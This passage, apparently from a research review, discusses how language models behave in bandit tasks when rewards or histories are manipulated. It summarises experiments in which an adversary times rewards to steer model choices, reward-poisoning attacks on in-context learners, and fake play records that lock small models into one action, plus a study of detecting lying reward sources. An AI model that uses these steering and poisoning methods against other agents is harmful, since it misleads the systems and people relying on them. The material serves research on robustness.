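| UCB | 1% | 18 |

At temperature 0, the figures fit a model that played the best arm in every round of two runs and never in the other eighteen. DORA asks the model for a list of candidate actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording, and draws one at random, almost uniformly at first and then increasingly favouring the top score. The exploration comes from the programmer's schedule. Choi and colleagues go further and let a version of LinUCB choose the peer, which makes regret provably sublinear again under that algorithm's assumptions.

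The newest models in these bandit tests are GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and developers have since released stronger ones. Models of the tested generation can mostly read a short record correctly, but they do not reliably choose to retry a doubtful arm.

### What happens when the rewards are false

Few experiments have given language models deliberately distorted rewards. The closest one is *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had models choose between two planets for 100 rounds in search of gold. A trained adversary chose the rounds in which each planet would yield gold, and had to give each planet exactly 25 such rounds. It raised the share of choices going to its target planet from 30% to 68% for GPT-3.5, from 38% to 94% for Gemini 1.5, from 57% to 93% for GPT-4 and from 62% to 95% for DeepSeek-V3.

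The models received the coins they saw, so the adversary manipulated the timing of rewards rather than falsifying the records. Because both planets offered the same total, settling on the target did not in itself lose them any coins. The experiment shows that an adversary can steer these models, but it doesn't measure how much true reward they would lose.

Other work approaches the question from the side:

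- *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret when an attacker can alter the prompt. The proof assumes that, at worst, the model chooses at random, which gives linear regret even without an attacker.
- *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, against an attacker that adds a fixed amount to each arm's rewards. Such data look exactly like honest data from different arms, so the defence can work only as far as training has taught the network which arms and attacks to expect.
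- *COBALT* (2026) gives coding models incorrect test cases and finds that even recent ones often abandon the behaviour they should keep. Training on such cases removes some of the problem.

The theory in earlier sections makes predictions for the missing experiment. In the five-button task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a greedy learner that started with one honest result from each button had a suffix failure in 48% of simulated runs. If an outsider records the best arm's first result as 0, the greedy learner abandons that arm for good with probability 0.96. A model that fails about as often as the greedy learner may be about as easy to trap, though GPT-4's choices didn't match the greedy learner's closely enough to be sure. With the prompt that made GPT-4 behave like Thompson sampling, the outsider would have to lower the best arm's results each time the model returned to it, as in the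 attacks of Jun and colleagues.

Small models may lock in even without false rewards. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repeats of one action, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. Fake records of plays with poor but believable rewards could be enough to keep the model choosing that action.

### Telling a lie from a change in the world

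A deceived model reads the record correctly, but the record is false. To test for this, an experimenter has to give the model a way to detect the deception. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, uses a game with two buttons, one of which pays. A source reports the results truthfully for four rounds. After that, the buttons may have swapped, the source may have begun reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. If only the buttons have swapped, the reports will always be the same as if only the source had changed, so more play can't distinguish these cases.

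The prompt then adds one verified record, which shows the true result of a single round next to what the source reported. This is enough to determine whether the source is lying, much as the checks in the last section were for a bandit algorithm. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B recognized a lying source at least 99% of the time. But Qwen judged an honest source to be lying in 38% of cases when nothing had changed and in 58% when the buttons had swapped. For Llama, the figures were 26% and 48%.

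To test whether the models had misread the prompt, Nik Khah also put the answer in it. When nothing had changed, Qwen then got every case right and Llama got 96% right, so the errors they made there without the answer came from drawing the wrong conclusion. When the buttons had been swapped, Qwen got only 89% right and Llama 74%, so misreading explains some of those errors.

For a bandit learner, false suspicion could cause lock-in. A model that wrongly believes the source is lying would take each report to mean its opposite, so it would abandon the button that gives rewards and count every honest report of 0 from the other button as a success. Nik Khah's models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. In the task of Guiomar and colleagues, extended reasoning helped most with interpreting evidence, so reasoning models might do better here, but Nik Khah's experiment didn't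 include any.
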